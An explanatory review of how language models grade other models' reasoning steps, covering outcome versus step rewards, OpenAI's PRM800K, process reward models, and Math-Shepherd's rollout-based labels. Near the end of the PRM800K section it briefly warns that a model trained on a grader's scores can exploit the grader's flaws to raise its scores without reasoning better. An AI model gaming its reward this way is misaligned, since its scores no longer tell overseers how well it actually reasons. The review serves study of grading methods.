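# Language Models That Grade Other Models' Reasoning, and How People Share the Work of Checking

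## Why grade the steps and not only the answer

A large language model is a computer program that writes text a fragment at a time, using patterns learned from a very large body of text. When a question requires reasoning, most current models write out that reasoning, called a reasoning trace or chain of thought, before giving the answer. Grading the trace piece by piece requires dividing it into steps, usually at each sentence or blank line. In their survey *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces*, Lee and Hockenmaier (2025) warn that these divisions depend on how a model formats its text, so a step in one study can be much larger than a step in another.

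A model's reasoning can be graded in two ways. An outcome reward depends only on the final answer, scoring 1 if it matches the answer key and 0 if it doesn't. Step grading judges each step separately. Outcome rewards are easy to compute, because a short program can compare the answer with the key. Step grading needs a reader who follows the argument, and models now write far more reasoning than people could read. So researchers have built graders, which are models that judge the output of other models. People then have to decide how far to trust these graders and which parts of the checking to keep doing themselves.

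### Two mistakes and a right answer

Advani (2026), in *When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons*, gives an example of a two-step solution to "What is 15% of 80?" Step 1 multiplies 80 by 0.2 instead of 0.15. Step 2 miscalculates 80 × 0.2 as 12, which is the correct answer to the original question.

The answer is right, since 80 × 0.15 = 12, but the solution makes two mistakes that happen to cancel. Advani points to the first, which is using 0.2 (20%) in place of 0.15. The second is the multiplication, since 80 × 0.2 is 16, not 12. An outcome reward gives this solution full marks, while a step grader should reject both lines. The difference matters when the question changes, because using 0.2 to find 15% of 60 and multiplying correctly gives 12 instead of 9.

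Real cases are often less clear-cut. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) includes an example in which a model works out how many face masks a man uses in two days. The model's arithmetic and its final answer, 12, are correct, but its reasoning relies partly on the nonsensical statement that "there are 2 days in a day".

In cases like this, whoever writes the grading rules must decide what counts as an error and which step contains it. Uesato and colleagues asked annotators for the first step with a major mistake, then treated that step and everything after it as incorrect. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) uses a similar rule for physics problems. If step 2 contains a misread height and a separate mistake in step 7 makes the final number correct, the error is at step 2, because that is the earliest false statement.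 Annotators also judged the answer and the reasoning separately, so a right answer with a bad step was an ordinary outcome.

### How often it happens

Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind ran the first thorough comparison of the two kinds of feedback. They used GSM8K, a set of 8,500 school word problems, and a model with 70 billion parameters (its adjustable numbers). One version of the model learned only from whether its final answers were right, while another learned to imitate complete solutions written by people. The two got almost the same share of final answers wrong, 23.5% and 22.3%.

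Human annotators then read 200 right-answer solutions from each version. They found a wrong step in 19.8% of the outcome-trained version's solutions and 11.4% of the imitator's. These figures are uncertain because annotators often disagreed. The 19.8% is an average over annotators, and it drops to 7.9% if an error counts only when both annotators marked it and rises to 31.7% if one was enough. The ranges for the two versions overlap. Still, two models can look equal when graded only on their answers and differ in how they reach them.

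Advani's figures for small models are much higher. Three models of seven or eight billion parameters answered questions in arithmetic, science and general knowledge, and 50% to 69% of their correct answers, depending on the model, rested on flawed reasoning. On GSM8K alone the range was 44% to 63%. Three other language models read the solutions and gave each step 1, 0.5 or 0, and a solution counted as flawed if its average fell below 0.8. This cut-off gives odd results, because a two-step solution with one half-marked step averages 0.75 and fails, while a five-step solution with one completely wrong step averages exactly 0.8 and passes. The percentages probably show only that flawed reasoning was common, and are probably not comparable with the 2022 ones.

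Problem difficulty seems to matter more than the exact method of counting. In *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) had people check solutions from 2024-generation models. The share of right answers with bad reasoning rose as the problems got harder. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) tested small models on synthetic school problems. On problems like those in training, nearly every right answer came with a valid trace. As the problems differed more from those in training, a right answer became weaker evidence of a valid trace, and doubling the training did not help.

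The alarming figures may not apply to the strongest models, for two reasons. First, Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026), in *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*, tested 24 models and found that the gap between right answers and right reasoning is smaller for the best and largest. Second, newer models write long traces full of false starts. According to *ReasoningFlow* (2026), most of the step errors in such traces don't affect the answer, because the model drops the line of thought or never uses the faulty result. A grader that counts every wrong step will therefore underrate these traces.

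Outcome rewards can also penalize useful reasoning when the final answer is wrong. *Double-Rollout Reinforcement Learning with Sampling-based Reward Estimation* (2026) reused the reasoning from finished attempts and had the model write new endings. A substantial fraction of the wrong-answer traces were on the way to a correct solution. Short right-answer traces on hard problems reached the right answer again only 74% of the time, even with 90% of the original reasoning kept.

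### What a grader is for

Trained graders for math word problems go back to Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, the OpenAI paper that introduced GSM8K. The team first trained a model to write solutions and sampled 100 for each training problem. A program labelled each solution correct or incorrect by its final answer alone. A second model, the verifier, learned from these labels to predict the probability that a solution is correct. For a new problem, the first model wrote 100 solutions and the system returned the one the verifier scored highest.

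This method, called best-of-N selection, samples N answers, scores them all, and keeps the top one. With a verifier, a 6-billion-parameter model slightly beat a 175-billion-parameter model without one. The gains stopped at about 400 samples and then reversed, which Cobbe and colleagues attribute to large searches eventually finding wrong solutions that the verifier scores highly. In tests by Wang and colleagues, more sampling also did not close the gap between how often the chosen answer was right and how often it was both right and properly reasoned.

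A grader can also supply the reward in reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and score. The model writes several solutions to one problem, each solution gets a reward, and the training procedure adjusts the parameters so that solutions with above-average rewards become more likely. In one common method the size of the push is

(reward − group average) ÷ group standard deviation.

If four solutions get outcome rewards of 1, 1, 0 and 0, the average and standard deviation are both 0.5. Subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation gives each right answer a training signal of +1 and each wrong answer −1. A right answer reached by faulty reasoning, as in the 15%-of-80 example, gets the same +1 as a sound one, so the model becomes more likely to reason that way again.

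In *FAPO*, Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on outcome rewards. Its accuracy climbed steadily, but the share of its right answers with flawed reasoning, as judged by a larger model, stayed near 30%. When they penalised those solutions, the model improved more slowly at first but ended up better at competition problems. They suggest that lucky shortcuts help a weak model get started but hold back a stronger one.

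A grader can learn to judge steps without being trained on step labels. Uesato and colleagues trained one grader on human step labels and another only on whether final answers were correct. The answer-trained grader agreed with the human step labels more often (85% of the time) than with the labels it had trained on (77%), probably because it is easier for a model to learn what a good step looks like than to work out the answer internally and compare it with the one given. A model trained to imitate human solutions and also rewarded by the answer-trained grader used flawed reasoning in only 3.4% of its right answers, the lowest rate in the study. Uesato and colleagues caution that these results may be specific to mathematics, where bad steps seldom lead to good answers.

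The remaining use is to help a person audit. A grader can pick out the parts worth reading when there is too much to read in full. Uesato and colleagues tried a simple version, in which the system declined to answer the 30% of questions where the grader's score was lowest. Final-answer errors on the rest fell from 14.1% to 2.7%. A person could then take the questions the system declined.

### Missed errors and false alarms

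A grader can pass something that is wrong, which is a missed error, or object to something that is right, which is a false alarm. Suppose a grader reads 100 solutions, all with the right final answer, of which 20 have flawed reasoning:

| | Grader reports an error | Grader reports none | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning is flawed | 16 | 4 (missed errors) | 20 |
| Reasoning is sound | 8 (false alarms) | 72 | 80 |
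| Total | 24 | 76 | 100 |

Recall is the share of the real errors that the grader caught: 16 of 20, or 80%. Precision is the share of its reports that were real: 16 of 24, or 67%. (Papers often write "false positive" and "false negative" instead, but they disagree about whether a "positive" is a correct solution or a detected error.)

A grader can easily raise its recall, the share of real errors it catches, by flagging more work as wrong. *Catching The Correct Answer Trap* (2026) tested whether models could find misconceptions behind school pupils' correct answers. Gemini 3 Flash caught 83.6% of the misconceptions and recognised 94.0% of the sound explanations as sound. Two open Llama models had similar recall but recognised only 55% to 68% of the sound explanations. Ding and colleagues also found that several graders flagged too much, including things like an unsimplified fraction.

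Precision also depends on how common errors are. If the grader in the table stays the same but the model it grades improves until only 3 solutions in 100 are flawed, then out of 1,000 solutions the grader catches 24 of the 30 flawed ones and raises 97 false alarms. About four in five of its reports are then mistaken, so someone who relied on it to decide what to read would soon stop using it.

### Is checking easier than solving?

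Checking an answer is usually easier than finding one, and the whole approach depends on this. To find two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to 8,051, a person might try dividing by one prime after another and succeed on the twenty-third, 83. Checking that 83 × 97 = 8,051 takes one multiplication. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) makes the general argument that anyone who can check answers can also find them by proposing candidates and testing each, so the difference between the two tasks is the work of searching. When the check is only an approximate judgment of quality, using it to choose answers improves the results on average but does not guarantee a good one.

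There is some direct evidence that checking is easier than solving for language models. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), three models graded their own solutions to hard mathematics problems, and the share of steps they graded correctly was consistently higher than the share they had written correctly. This result is less impressive than it sounds, because a grader that approved every step would be right about exactly the share that had been written correctly. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (Naik, Shabadi and colleagues, 2026) found that small open models came within about 10% of frontier models at telling good competition proofs from bad, a much smaller gap than their difference in size would suggest.

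The advantage can disappear or reverse. If a question has many acceptable answers, producing one may be trivial and judging an arbitrary one hard. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) gives the example of naming two networks of points and lines with different structures. Anyone can do this by giving the networks different numbers of lines, but deciding whether two networks supplied by someone else differ in structure can be far harder.

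A more practical difficulty is that a grader without an answer key often has to solve the problem itself. In *Variation in Verification* (2025), graders rejected more correct answers as problems got harder, and in the hard set 39.1% of these wrongful rejections contained a mistake in the grader's own solution. Naik and colleagues describe graders that wrongly accept proofs, either by repeating the flawed argument and approving it or by quietly supplying a missing justification and giving the proof credit for it. The strictest of their three standard sets of instructions nearly eliminated missed errors for most models, mainly by making them reject more proofs overall, including good ones.

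Adding graders helps less than one might hope. In *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026), eight model judges assessed 11,015 wrong answers to competition mathematics problems. A third of the answers were each accepted by at least six judges, so a majority vote would have approved them. The clear exception is a machine-checked proof, in which a program verifies each line against fixed rules of logic.

### Three jobs in any evaluation

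Checking involves three jobs. The first is setting the standard, which means deciding what counts as correct and supplying the reference answers or the definition of an error. The second is grading the items. The third is auditing the grader by comparing its verdicts with more trustworthy judgments. People and machines can split these jobs in different ways, and the phrase "automatic evaluation" tends to obscure which jobs have passed from people to machines.

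Cobbe and colleagues had contractors write the problems and solutions, and had others solve the problems again to catch mistakes. A verifier did the grading, and they audited the results against the answer key. Uesato and colleagues also wanted to assess the reasoning, which an answer key can't check, so they paid people to read solutions, both to train the step grader and to audit the results. The training labels covered only 1,560 solutions, far fewer than in PRM800K, the collection of human step labels that OpenAI released the following year.

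Grading is the first job that people hand over. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes a ladder that starts with a human judgment on every item and moves to graders that apply human criteria repeatedly. It says that even at the upper rungs, people may still provide independent audits, among other things.

Automating the audit as well risks repeating the model judges' mistakes. Advani used the three judges' verdicts to train a small, fast program that flags flawed solutions for human review. Its precision of 0.88 and recall of 0.87 measure agreement with the judges. The judges themselves were checked by measuring agreement between raters on 500 steps, and such agreement stays high when all the raters make the same mistake.

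## OpenAI's PRM800K: people label steps and a model learns to grade them

Uesato and colleagues trained their step grader on 9,856 human labels for steps in school word problems. OpenAI's PRM800K, released in May 2023, has about 800,000 step labels for much harder problems. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2024) explains how OpenAI collected the labels and trained a grader on them. The grader is a process reward model (PRM), a model that learns to score each step, usually with the probability that it is correct.

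The problems came from MATH, a set of 12,500 competition problems with short answers that a program can check. A version of GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, wrote the solutions. Lightman and colleagues wanted to know which kind of feedback produces the grader that best picks out correct solutions, and they did not try to improve GPT-4's own problem-solving.

### How people labelled the steps

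The team first trained GPT-4 to put each step on its own line. Labellers then saw a problem, its correct final answer and GPT-4's solution. They did not see a worked solution, because that might have biased them toward one route. They gave each line one of three labels:

- **Positive:** the step is correct, reasonable and easy to verify, and it moves the solution forward.
- **Neutral:** the step is correct, reasonable and easy to verify, but makes no progress.
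- **Negative:** anything else.

Even a true step got a negative label if checking it took pencil and paper, because the solution should have explained it better. Labelers also used the neutral label for ambiguous steps, such as subtly misleading ones. This let the team decide later whether to count neutral steps as right or wrong.

Lee and Hockenmaier distinguish a step's validity (it contains no errors) from its utility (it helps to reach the right answer). A positive label in PRM800K requires both. The grader therefore mostly measures validity if neutral steps count as correct, but also measures utility if they count as incorrect.

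The problem in one record of the collection is to find the greatest common factor of 200,000 and 20!, the product of the whole numbers from 1 to 20. GPT-4 restates the goal in its first line and proposes factoring both numbers in its second. The labeller marked both lines neutral. In the third line, GPT-4 writes 200,000 as 2⁵ × 10⁴, which equals 320,000. The labeller marked that line negative and graded none of the thirteen lines that followed.

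Stopping at the first error kept the comparison with answer-based feedback simple. For a correct solution, both kinds of feedback indicate that every step is right. For an incorrect one, both indicate that there is a mistake, and the step labels add only its location. Stopping there also saved work. Without an answer key, a person has to look for the first mistake to decide whether a solution is correct, so recording its location takes almost no extra work. Labelers also didn't have to decide whether a line that follows correctly from a false one is itself correct.

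At first, labellers rated several possible next steps at each point in a solution, and could write their own if all of them were bad. Many of the resulting solutions contained long runs of reasonable steps that made no progress, and labellers spent much of their time reading these steps. The team dropped this format after collecting about 5% of the labels.

The researchers set the standard by labelling a set of solutions themselves. They gave 30 of these to every candidate and admitted only those who agreed with them at least 75% of the time. They mixed 10 to 20 more into each later round and removed labellers whose quality dropped too far. A labeller could disagree with the researchers on a quarter of the screening questions and still be admitted, so the labels contain a fair amount of individual judgment.

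People gave 1,085,590 labels to 101,599 solutions. After the team removed quality-control items and unfinished work, about 800,000 labels remained. They cover 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems, at roughly eleven labels per solution.

### From step labels to one score

The PRM is a version of GPT-4. It reads a problem and a solution, and at the end of each step it predicts the label as a single token (the unit of text that a language model produces). Training adjusts the model's parameters to make the human labeller's choice more probable. The trained model can then give a probability for every step in one pass over a solution.

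Choosing between solutions requires a single number for each. Lightman and colleagues multiplied the step probabilities:

score = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

Here p₁ is the probability that step 1 is correct, and so on up to pₙ for the last step. If each probability is conditional on the earlier steps being correct, the product is the probability that the whole solution is free of errors.

Suppose the question is how many whole numbers from 1 to 100 are divisible by 2 or 5. The table shows two five-step solutions with invented probabilities.

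| Step | Solution A | Probability | Solution B | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 numbers are divisible by 2 | 0.98 | 50 numbers are divisible by 2 | 0.98 |
| 2 | 20 numbers are divisible by 5 | 0.98 | 20 numbers are divisible by 5 | 0.98 |
| 3 | 10 numbers are divisible by both | 0.95 | No number is divisible by both | 0.10 |
| 4 | 50 + 20 − 10 = 60 | 0.96 | 50 + 20 = 70 | 0.90 |
| 5 | The answer is 60 | 0.97 | The answer is 70 | 0.90 |
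| Product | | 0.85 | | 0.08 |

Solution A scores far higher when the step scores are multiplied. If they were averaged instead, B would still get 0.77 against A's 0.97, because its four high-scoring steps would partly offset the bad one.

Multiplying step scores penalizes solutions just for being long. Thirty steps at 0.97 each give 0.40, while a five-step solution with one step at 0.50 and the rest at 0.97 gets 0.44, even though one of its steps is much more doubtful. The formula may not matter much in practice. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling*, tried the product, the average, the lowest step probability and the last one, and found only marginal differences. Length is a more basic problem. They proved, under certain assumptions about how a grader's errors vary, that a PRM's error grows at least in proportion to the number of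 steps, while the error of a grader that scores the whole solution at once has a limit that doesn't depend on length.

### Choosing among 1,860 solutions

In the main test, GPT-4 generated up to 1,860 solutions to each of 500 MATH problems that the team had kept out of training. The team compared graders by best-of-N selection, in which each grader picks the solution it scores highest, and a program checked the final answer of each solution picked.

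The team compared the PRM with two alternatives. One was an answer-trained grader like the one Cobbe and colleagues had built. The team trained its version on 100 solutions per problem, nearly all labelled using the answer key. The other was majority voting, which takes the most common final answer and uses no grader. The team also ran a smaller test on 234 questions from recent US school exams and mathematics competitions, with 100 solutions per question.

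| Method | MATH problems solved | Recent exam questions solved |
|---|---|---|
| PRM | 78.2% | 72.9% |
| Answer-trained grader | 72.4% | 63.8% |
| Majority voting | 69.6% | 61.3% |

On MATH, the PRM solved 391 problems, 29 more than the answer-trained grader. It led at every number of samples tested, and its lead grew as the number increased. This is encouraging because Cobbe and colleagues' verifier got worse when choosing among very many samples. The PRM also came first on each of the exams. The answer-trained grader beat plain voting only on the competition questions, and did worse than voting on calculus, chemistry and physics.

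Lightman and colleagues attribute the PRM's advantage to how much a grader can learn from each label. Most attempts at a hard problem contain an error somewhere, so labeling a whole attempt as wrong adds little information, and the grader must still infer where the error is. A step label gives the error's location and confirms that the earlier steps were fine.

The main test can't establish this explanation, because the two graders learned from different solutions. The answer-trained grader had about ten times as many as the PRM, sampled at random, while the team had chosen most of the PRM's training solutions for being misleading.

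### Finding the solutions most worth labelling

People waste time when they label solutions with obvious mistakes that the PRM already catches. The team therefore used active learning, in which the current version of a model helps choose which examples people label next.

The main collection ran in ten rounds. In each, GPT-4 wrote several solutions per problem and the current PRM scored them. A program checked the final answers, and people labelled the highest-scoring solutions among those with wrong answers. The team retrained the PRM on the new labels before the next round. If the PRM had given step 3 of solution B a probability of 0.90 instead of 0.10, B would have scored 0.70 and been a good candidate for labelling, because its answer is wrong, so it must contain a mistake, and the high score suggests that the PRM missed it.

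This lowered the share of solutions that ended in the right answer from 85.1% in the small early batch to 13.2% in the main collection. Labellers still marked 74.1% of the steps in the main collection as correct, because even a failed solution often begins with correct steps.

The method needs an answer key to find wrong solutions, and it mostly passes over solutions that reach the right answer through bad reasoning, like the 15%-of-80 example. Step grading is supposed to catch those solutions. *Efficient Process Reward Model Training via Active Learning* (2025) describes a selection rule that could avoid these problems by training several PRMs and picking the solutions on which their predictions are uncertain.

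### A large PRM in place of the labellers

Collecting human labels was too expensive to repeat under different conditions, so the team used the large PRM in place of human labellers and trained much smaller graders on its judgments. The small models' initial training had used roughly 200 times less computing power.

A small model wrote between 1 and 200 solutions per problem. The team then trained three kinds of grader on exactly the same solutions, changing only the feedback:

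- step labels from the large PRM;
- one verdict per solution from the large PRM;
- one verdict per solution from the answer key.

Each grader then chose among 500 solutions per test problem. Graders trained on step labels did best at every amount of training data. Training on the large PRM's verdicts on whole solutions also worked noticeably better than training on the answer key's, which Lightman and colleagues attribute to the PRM rejecting solutions that reach the right answer through faulty reasoning. So some of the advantage of step grading probably comes from better verdicts on whole solutions. But step labels still gave better results than the PRM's whole-solution verdicts, which is good evidence that knowing where the error is helps.

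The same experiment may explain why Uesato and colleagues had earlier found little difference in final-answer accuracy between step labels and answer labels. A small number of step labels worked about as well as a large number of answer labels, and step labels did better when both were plentiful.

The team also used the large PRM to measure how much labelling active learning saves. They trained a small PRM on one solution per problem and used it to score 1,000 more for each problem. They filled 80% of each training set with the highest-scoring solutions that had wrong answers, and the other 20% with the highest-scoring solutions that remained. The large PRM then graded the selected solutions. The team estimated that this method was about 2.6 times as data-efficient as choosing solutions at random, so 38 labelled solutions chosen this way were roughly as useful for training as 100 random ones.

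That figure comes from a simulation in which a model did the labelling, and the procedure differed from the one the team had used with people. When they tried retraining the PRM used for selection between rounds, as they had when collecting labels from people, training became unstable and the final graders were no better. They still expected some form of retraining to help, but had no concrete evidence that it would.

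This is an early case of a model setting the standard as well as grading. Lightman and colleagues conclude that a large PRM can reliably approximate human supervision for smaller ones. Their evidence is indirect because none of the small graders in the comparison learned from human labels, and the only independent check was the answer key. If the large PRM regularly approves a certain kind of bad step, a small grader can learn to approve it too, and checking against the answer key will reveal the problem only when the final answer is wrong.

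### How far the results extend

The main experiment checked only whether the solution the PRM chose had the right final answer, so a solution with a bad step and a right answer counted as a success. The 78.2% score therefore doesn't measure how often the PRM would agree with an expert about a particular step, which other researchers later tested directly.

Contamination is a smaller concern. People discuss MATH problems online, so some probably appeared in GPT-4's training data. The team removed matching text from the additional mathematics data they used, but this can't catch every rephrased problem. The absolute scores may therefore be somewhat too high. The ranking is probably right, though, because any leak should have helped all three methods, and the PRM also scored highest on the recent exams, which came out after OpenAI had assembled GPT-4's initial training data.

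These scores are now out of date. By early 2025 the best models solved more than 95% of the same 500 problems in a single attempt, which leaves a grader almost no room to improve the results by choosing among 1,860 solutions.

It is less clear whether step grading has the same advantage outside mathematics. OpenAI acknowledged that nobody knew in its announcement of the work, *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023). Lee and colleagues later confirmed the PRM's advantage in mathematics, using PRM800K for training, but across 14 subjects, including law and health, a PRM only tied with an answer-trained grader of the same type.

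That tie may be due to the labels, which in the 14-subject test came from another language model rather than people. When Lee and colleagues deliberately flipped some of PRM800K's labels, the PRM was highly sensitive to the errors. The comparison therefore can't show whether the weakness lies in step grading itself or in the model-generated labels.

They also found that PRMs did particularly badly on solutions with a wrong step and a right final answer, which made up 15.3% of their mathematics test set. They interpret these as cases where the model recovered from a mistake and the PRM failed to detect the recovery. Some surely are, and a PRM that learned only from steps up to the first error has had little chance to learn to recognize recoveries. But the group also includes solutions that reached the right answer by luck, which a step grader should reject.

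In its announcement, OpenAI presented step feedback as good for safety because it directly trains a model to reason in ways that people endorse. OpenAI also described the result as a "negative alignment tax", meaning that the safer method performed better. But the experiments used the PRM only to choose among finished solutions, and GPT-4 never received its scores as a reward. The 2023 results therefore support using a PRM to select solutions, but they don't show whether it is useful for training. A model rewarded with a PRM's scores can learn to exploit the grader's flaws and raise its scores without reasoning any better, as *VeriGate* (2026) warns.

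Researchers also have not agreed on what counts as a step, according to *TRACES* (2026). They may split reasoning at sentences or blank lines, have the model insert special markers, or ask a model to make the cuts. Lightman and colleagues avoided the question by training GPT-4 to write one step per line, but most models' reasoning isn't divided so neatly. The choice of method can affect grades, because a PRM may mark down a valid thought when a cut falls in the middle of it, according to *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025).

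The most immediate obstacle to repeating the project was the cost of the labels. The person who labelled the 20! problem spent more than four and a half minutes on it, including time rating alternatives to the faulty line. At that pace, labelling all 101,599 solutions would take nearly 8,000 hours, although a single record is a very rough guide. Labelling work in research mathematics, law or medicine would require scarcer and more expensive people. Researchers soon looked for substitutes. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) mentions constructing step labels automatically and taking them from formal verification tools, which check steps against fixed rules.

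## Math-Shepherd: step labels produced without people

Seven months after OpenAI released PRM800K, *Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) described a way to label steps with only an answer key and a lot of computing power. The team, which included researchers at Peking University and the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, called a step good if a model could continue from it to the right answer. They took the idea from Monte Carlo tree search, which game-playing programs use to judge a position by playing on from it many times.

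### How rollouts become labels

To label a step, a program gives a language model the problem and the solution up to and including that step. The model writes N different endings, called rollouts, and the program compares each final answer with the answer key. Wang, Li and colleagues turned the results into a label in two ways:

hard label = 1 if at least one rollout reaches the known answer, otherwise 0

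soft label = (number of rollouts that reach the known answer) ÷ N

Take the earlier solution that counts the whole numbers from 1 to 100 divisible by 2 or 5 and gets 70 instead of 60. With eight rollouts per step, the results might look like this (the counts are invented):

| Step | Text | Rollouts that reach 60 | Hard label | Soft label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 numbers are divisible by 2 | 8 of 8 | 1 | 1.00 |
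| 2 | 20 numbers are divisible by 5 | 7 of 8 | 1 | 0.88 |
| 3 | No number is divisible by both | 1 of 8 | 1 | 0.13 |
| 4 | 50 + 20 = 70 | 0 of 8 | 0 | 0.00 |
| 5 | The answer is 70 | 0 of 8 | 0 | 0.00 |

Step 3 is false, because 10, 20, 30 and so on are divisible by both. In one rollout the model corrects this error, which is enough to give step 3 a hard label of 1. The hard labels therefore place the first error at step 4 instead of step 3.

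People still supply the problems and the answers, but nobody has to read the steps. Wang, Li and colleagues labelled about 440,000 solutions to GSM8K and MATH problems, using a 7-billion-parameter model to write eight rollouts per step. A ten-step solution needs about 80 rollouts, which takes considerable computing, though they say it still costs far less than human labelling. They trained their PRM on the hard labels, mainly for convenience, and found no substantial difference with soft labels.

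### Gains in selection and in training

For the selection test, a model wrote 256 solutions to each problem. The PRM scored every step, and each solution received the lowest of its step scores. The table shows the percentage of the 500 MATH test problems solved.

| Model writing the solutions | Majority voting | Answer-trained grader | Math-Shepherd |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-70B | 39.4 | 40.4 | 44.5 |
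| LLemma-34B | 44.2 | 43.7 | 46.0 |
| DeepSeek-67B | 45.4 | 45.3 | 47.0 |

On the easier GSM8K problems, the PRM beat the answer-trained grader by only 0.7 to 1.4 percentage points. Wang, Li and colleagues suggest that these problems take fewer steps, so grading each step helps less.

Math-Shepherd also used the PRM for reinforcement learning, which OpenAI had not tried with its own. The model being trained got a reward after every step instead of one reward at the end. Mistral-7B's accuracy rose from 77.9% to 84.1% on GSM8K and from 28.6% to 33.0% on MATH. Rewards from a grader trained on final answers raised it to 81.8% and 31.3%, so about three-fifths of the improvement didn't depend on grading steps.

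Training with the PRM improved Mistral-7B, but the PRM was then less accurate than majority voting at choosing among the model's solutions. When the improved model wrote 256 solutions to each MATH problem, picking the one the PRM scored highest solved 41.1% of the problems, and majority voting solved 42.3%. Wang, Li and colleagues think the original PRM was no longer good enough to supervise the stronger model.

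### Wrong steps that score high and right steps that score low

A rollout label measures whether a particular model can still reach the answer. The label often matches whether the step is correct, but it can differ.

Suppose a solution to "Is 91 prime?" begins "91 = 3 × 31". This step is false, because 3 × 31 is 93. But a model that accepts it will still answer "no", which is correct because 91 is 7 × 13. All eight rollouts may therefore reach the correct answer, which gives the false step the maximum soft label of 1.

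Now suppose the question asks for the smallest prime factor of 8,051, and a solution begins by correctly observing that 8,051 is odd, so the factor isn't 2. Finding the answer, 83, by trying each prime in order takes 22 more divisions. A weak model may make a mistake in all eight rollouts, which would give the correct step a label of 0.

Extra rollouts don't solve the problem for hard labels. If a model recovers from a wrong step with probability p in each rollout, the chance that the step gets a hard label of 1 is

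1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

If each rollout has a 10% chance of reaching the correct answer, the chance that at least one does is 34% with four rollouts, 57% with eight and 81% with sixteen. But with fewer rollouts, those from a correct step in a hard problem are more likely to all fail. Soft labels become more precise with more rollouts, but they still estimate the chance of reaching the answer.

Wang, Li and colleagues saw this effect when they checked the labels on 160 GSM8K steps by hand. With a 70-billion-parameter model writing four rollouts per step, 86% of the hard labels were right, and accuracy fell as the number of rollouts grew. Accuracy is probably lower across the whole collection, which also covers the harder MATH problems and used a much smaller model for its rollouts.

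The trained PRM can make the same kind of mistake. Wang, Li and colleagues show a solution to a Hungarian exam question that the PRM correctly preferred to one with a wrong final answer. The second step of the preferred solution adds the six terms from 18, 18 + d up to 18 + 5d and gets 108 + 30d. The correct sum is 108 + 15d, but the PRM gave the step a score of 0.85, and the solution still reaches the right answer.

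In the terms of Lee and Hockenmaier, rollout labels are utility data, while human correctness labels are validity data.

### Rollouts, a model judge and people compared

The team behind Qwen, Alibaba's family of language models, saw how much this matters when it tried to build a PRM with the same method (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025, *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*). It used about 500,000 problems, with six to eight solutions to each and eight rollouts per step. The resulting graders were no better than majority voting at choosing among eight solutions, and much worse at finding errors than a grader trained on PRM800K.

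They then compared labels from rollouts, a model judge (Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct) and people. The first two sets covered the same 860,000 solutions, and the human labels came from PRM800K. The team trained a 7-billion-parameter grader on each set, and another on Math-Shepherd's published data.

Two tests measured the graders. In best-of-N selection, the grader picked one of eight solutions to each problem, and the results were averaged over seven sets of problems. In ProcessBench, the grader had to find the first wrong step in a solution or report that there was none. A high score on ProcessBench requires both finding errors and accepting sound solutions.

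| Source of step labels | Solutions labelled | Problems solved, best of eight | ProcessBench score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rollouts, Math-Shepherd's data | 440,000 | 64.3% | 28.9 |
| Rollouts, Qwen team's data | 860,000 | 65.9% | 40.1 |
| Model judge | 860,000 | 65.3% | 46.5 |
| People, PRM800K | 264,000 | 64.9% | 56.5 |

Of the three kinds of labels, the Qwen team's rollout labels came first in selection and the human labels came last. The order was reversed on ProcessBench, where the differences are large, while those in selection are about one percentage point. The rollout and judge labels make the fairest comparison because only they cover the same solutions. The human labels cover GPT-4's solutions to MATH problems, but the grader trained on them still did best on the two olympiad-level parts of ProcessBench.

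Zhang and colleagues explain the reversal by noting that selection counts only the final answer, so a grader can score lower for rejecting a right answer with bad reasoning. Rollout labels suit this test because they also predict whether the final answer will be right. Wang, Li and colleagues had reported that their labels worked better than PRM800K for selection on MATH, and attributed this to having four times as much data and solutions closer to those in the test. Both explanations may be true, but better selection doesn't show that the labels are more accurate.

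A grader trained on rollouts also needs a different way of combining its step scores. Each score already estimates the chance that the whole solution will succeed, so multiplying them counts the same doubt repeatedly. If that chance stays at 0.5 through five steps, the product is about 0.03. Zhang and colleagues found that the last step's score worked best for these graders, which makes them behave much like graders that judge only the answer.

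### Keeping only the labels that agree

To fix this, the Qwen team kept a solution only when the rollouts and the model judge agreed on where the error was. This left about 40% of the 860,000 solutions. A grader trained on these did much better on ProcessBench than one trained on all the rollout labels, and about as well as one trained on all the judge's labels.

The filter probably works because the two methods fail for different reasons. Rollouts mislabel a step when the model writing them gets lucky or can't finish the problem, while a judge is more likely to be misled by an argument that sounds right. The two methods will sometimes make the same mistake, but they are less likely to pick the same wrong line by accident. The filter also discards more than half the data, and the solutions it discards may well be the hardest to judge.

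The team then applied the filter to a larger set of 3 million examples, which left 1.5 million. Hard labels clearly outperformed soft ones on the filtered data, though the two had differed little before filtering. The most lenient rule, which marks a step correct if at least one of eight rollouts succeeds, also worked better than any stricter one. A stricter rule would reject more of the correct steps that a model has trouble completing, although the lenient rule can easily accept a wrong step because of a lucky rollout.

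The finished 7-billion-parameter grader scored 73.5 on ProcessBench. Two OpenAI models from 2024 that the team used as judges, GPT-4o and o1-mini, scored 61.9 and 87.9. The improvement was largest on solutions with right answers and flawed reasoning, where rollout labels are weakest. On 259 such solutions to olympiad-level problems, the new grader found the error in 56.0%, compared with 14.7% for Math-Shepherd's PRM.

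Machines could therefore produce better training labels than PRM800K, at least by this measure, but the team needed human judgments to show this. If it had judged its graders only by final answers, as Wang, Li and colleagues mostly had, the rollout labels would have looked best.

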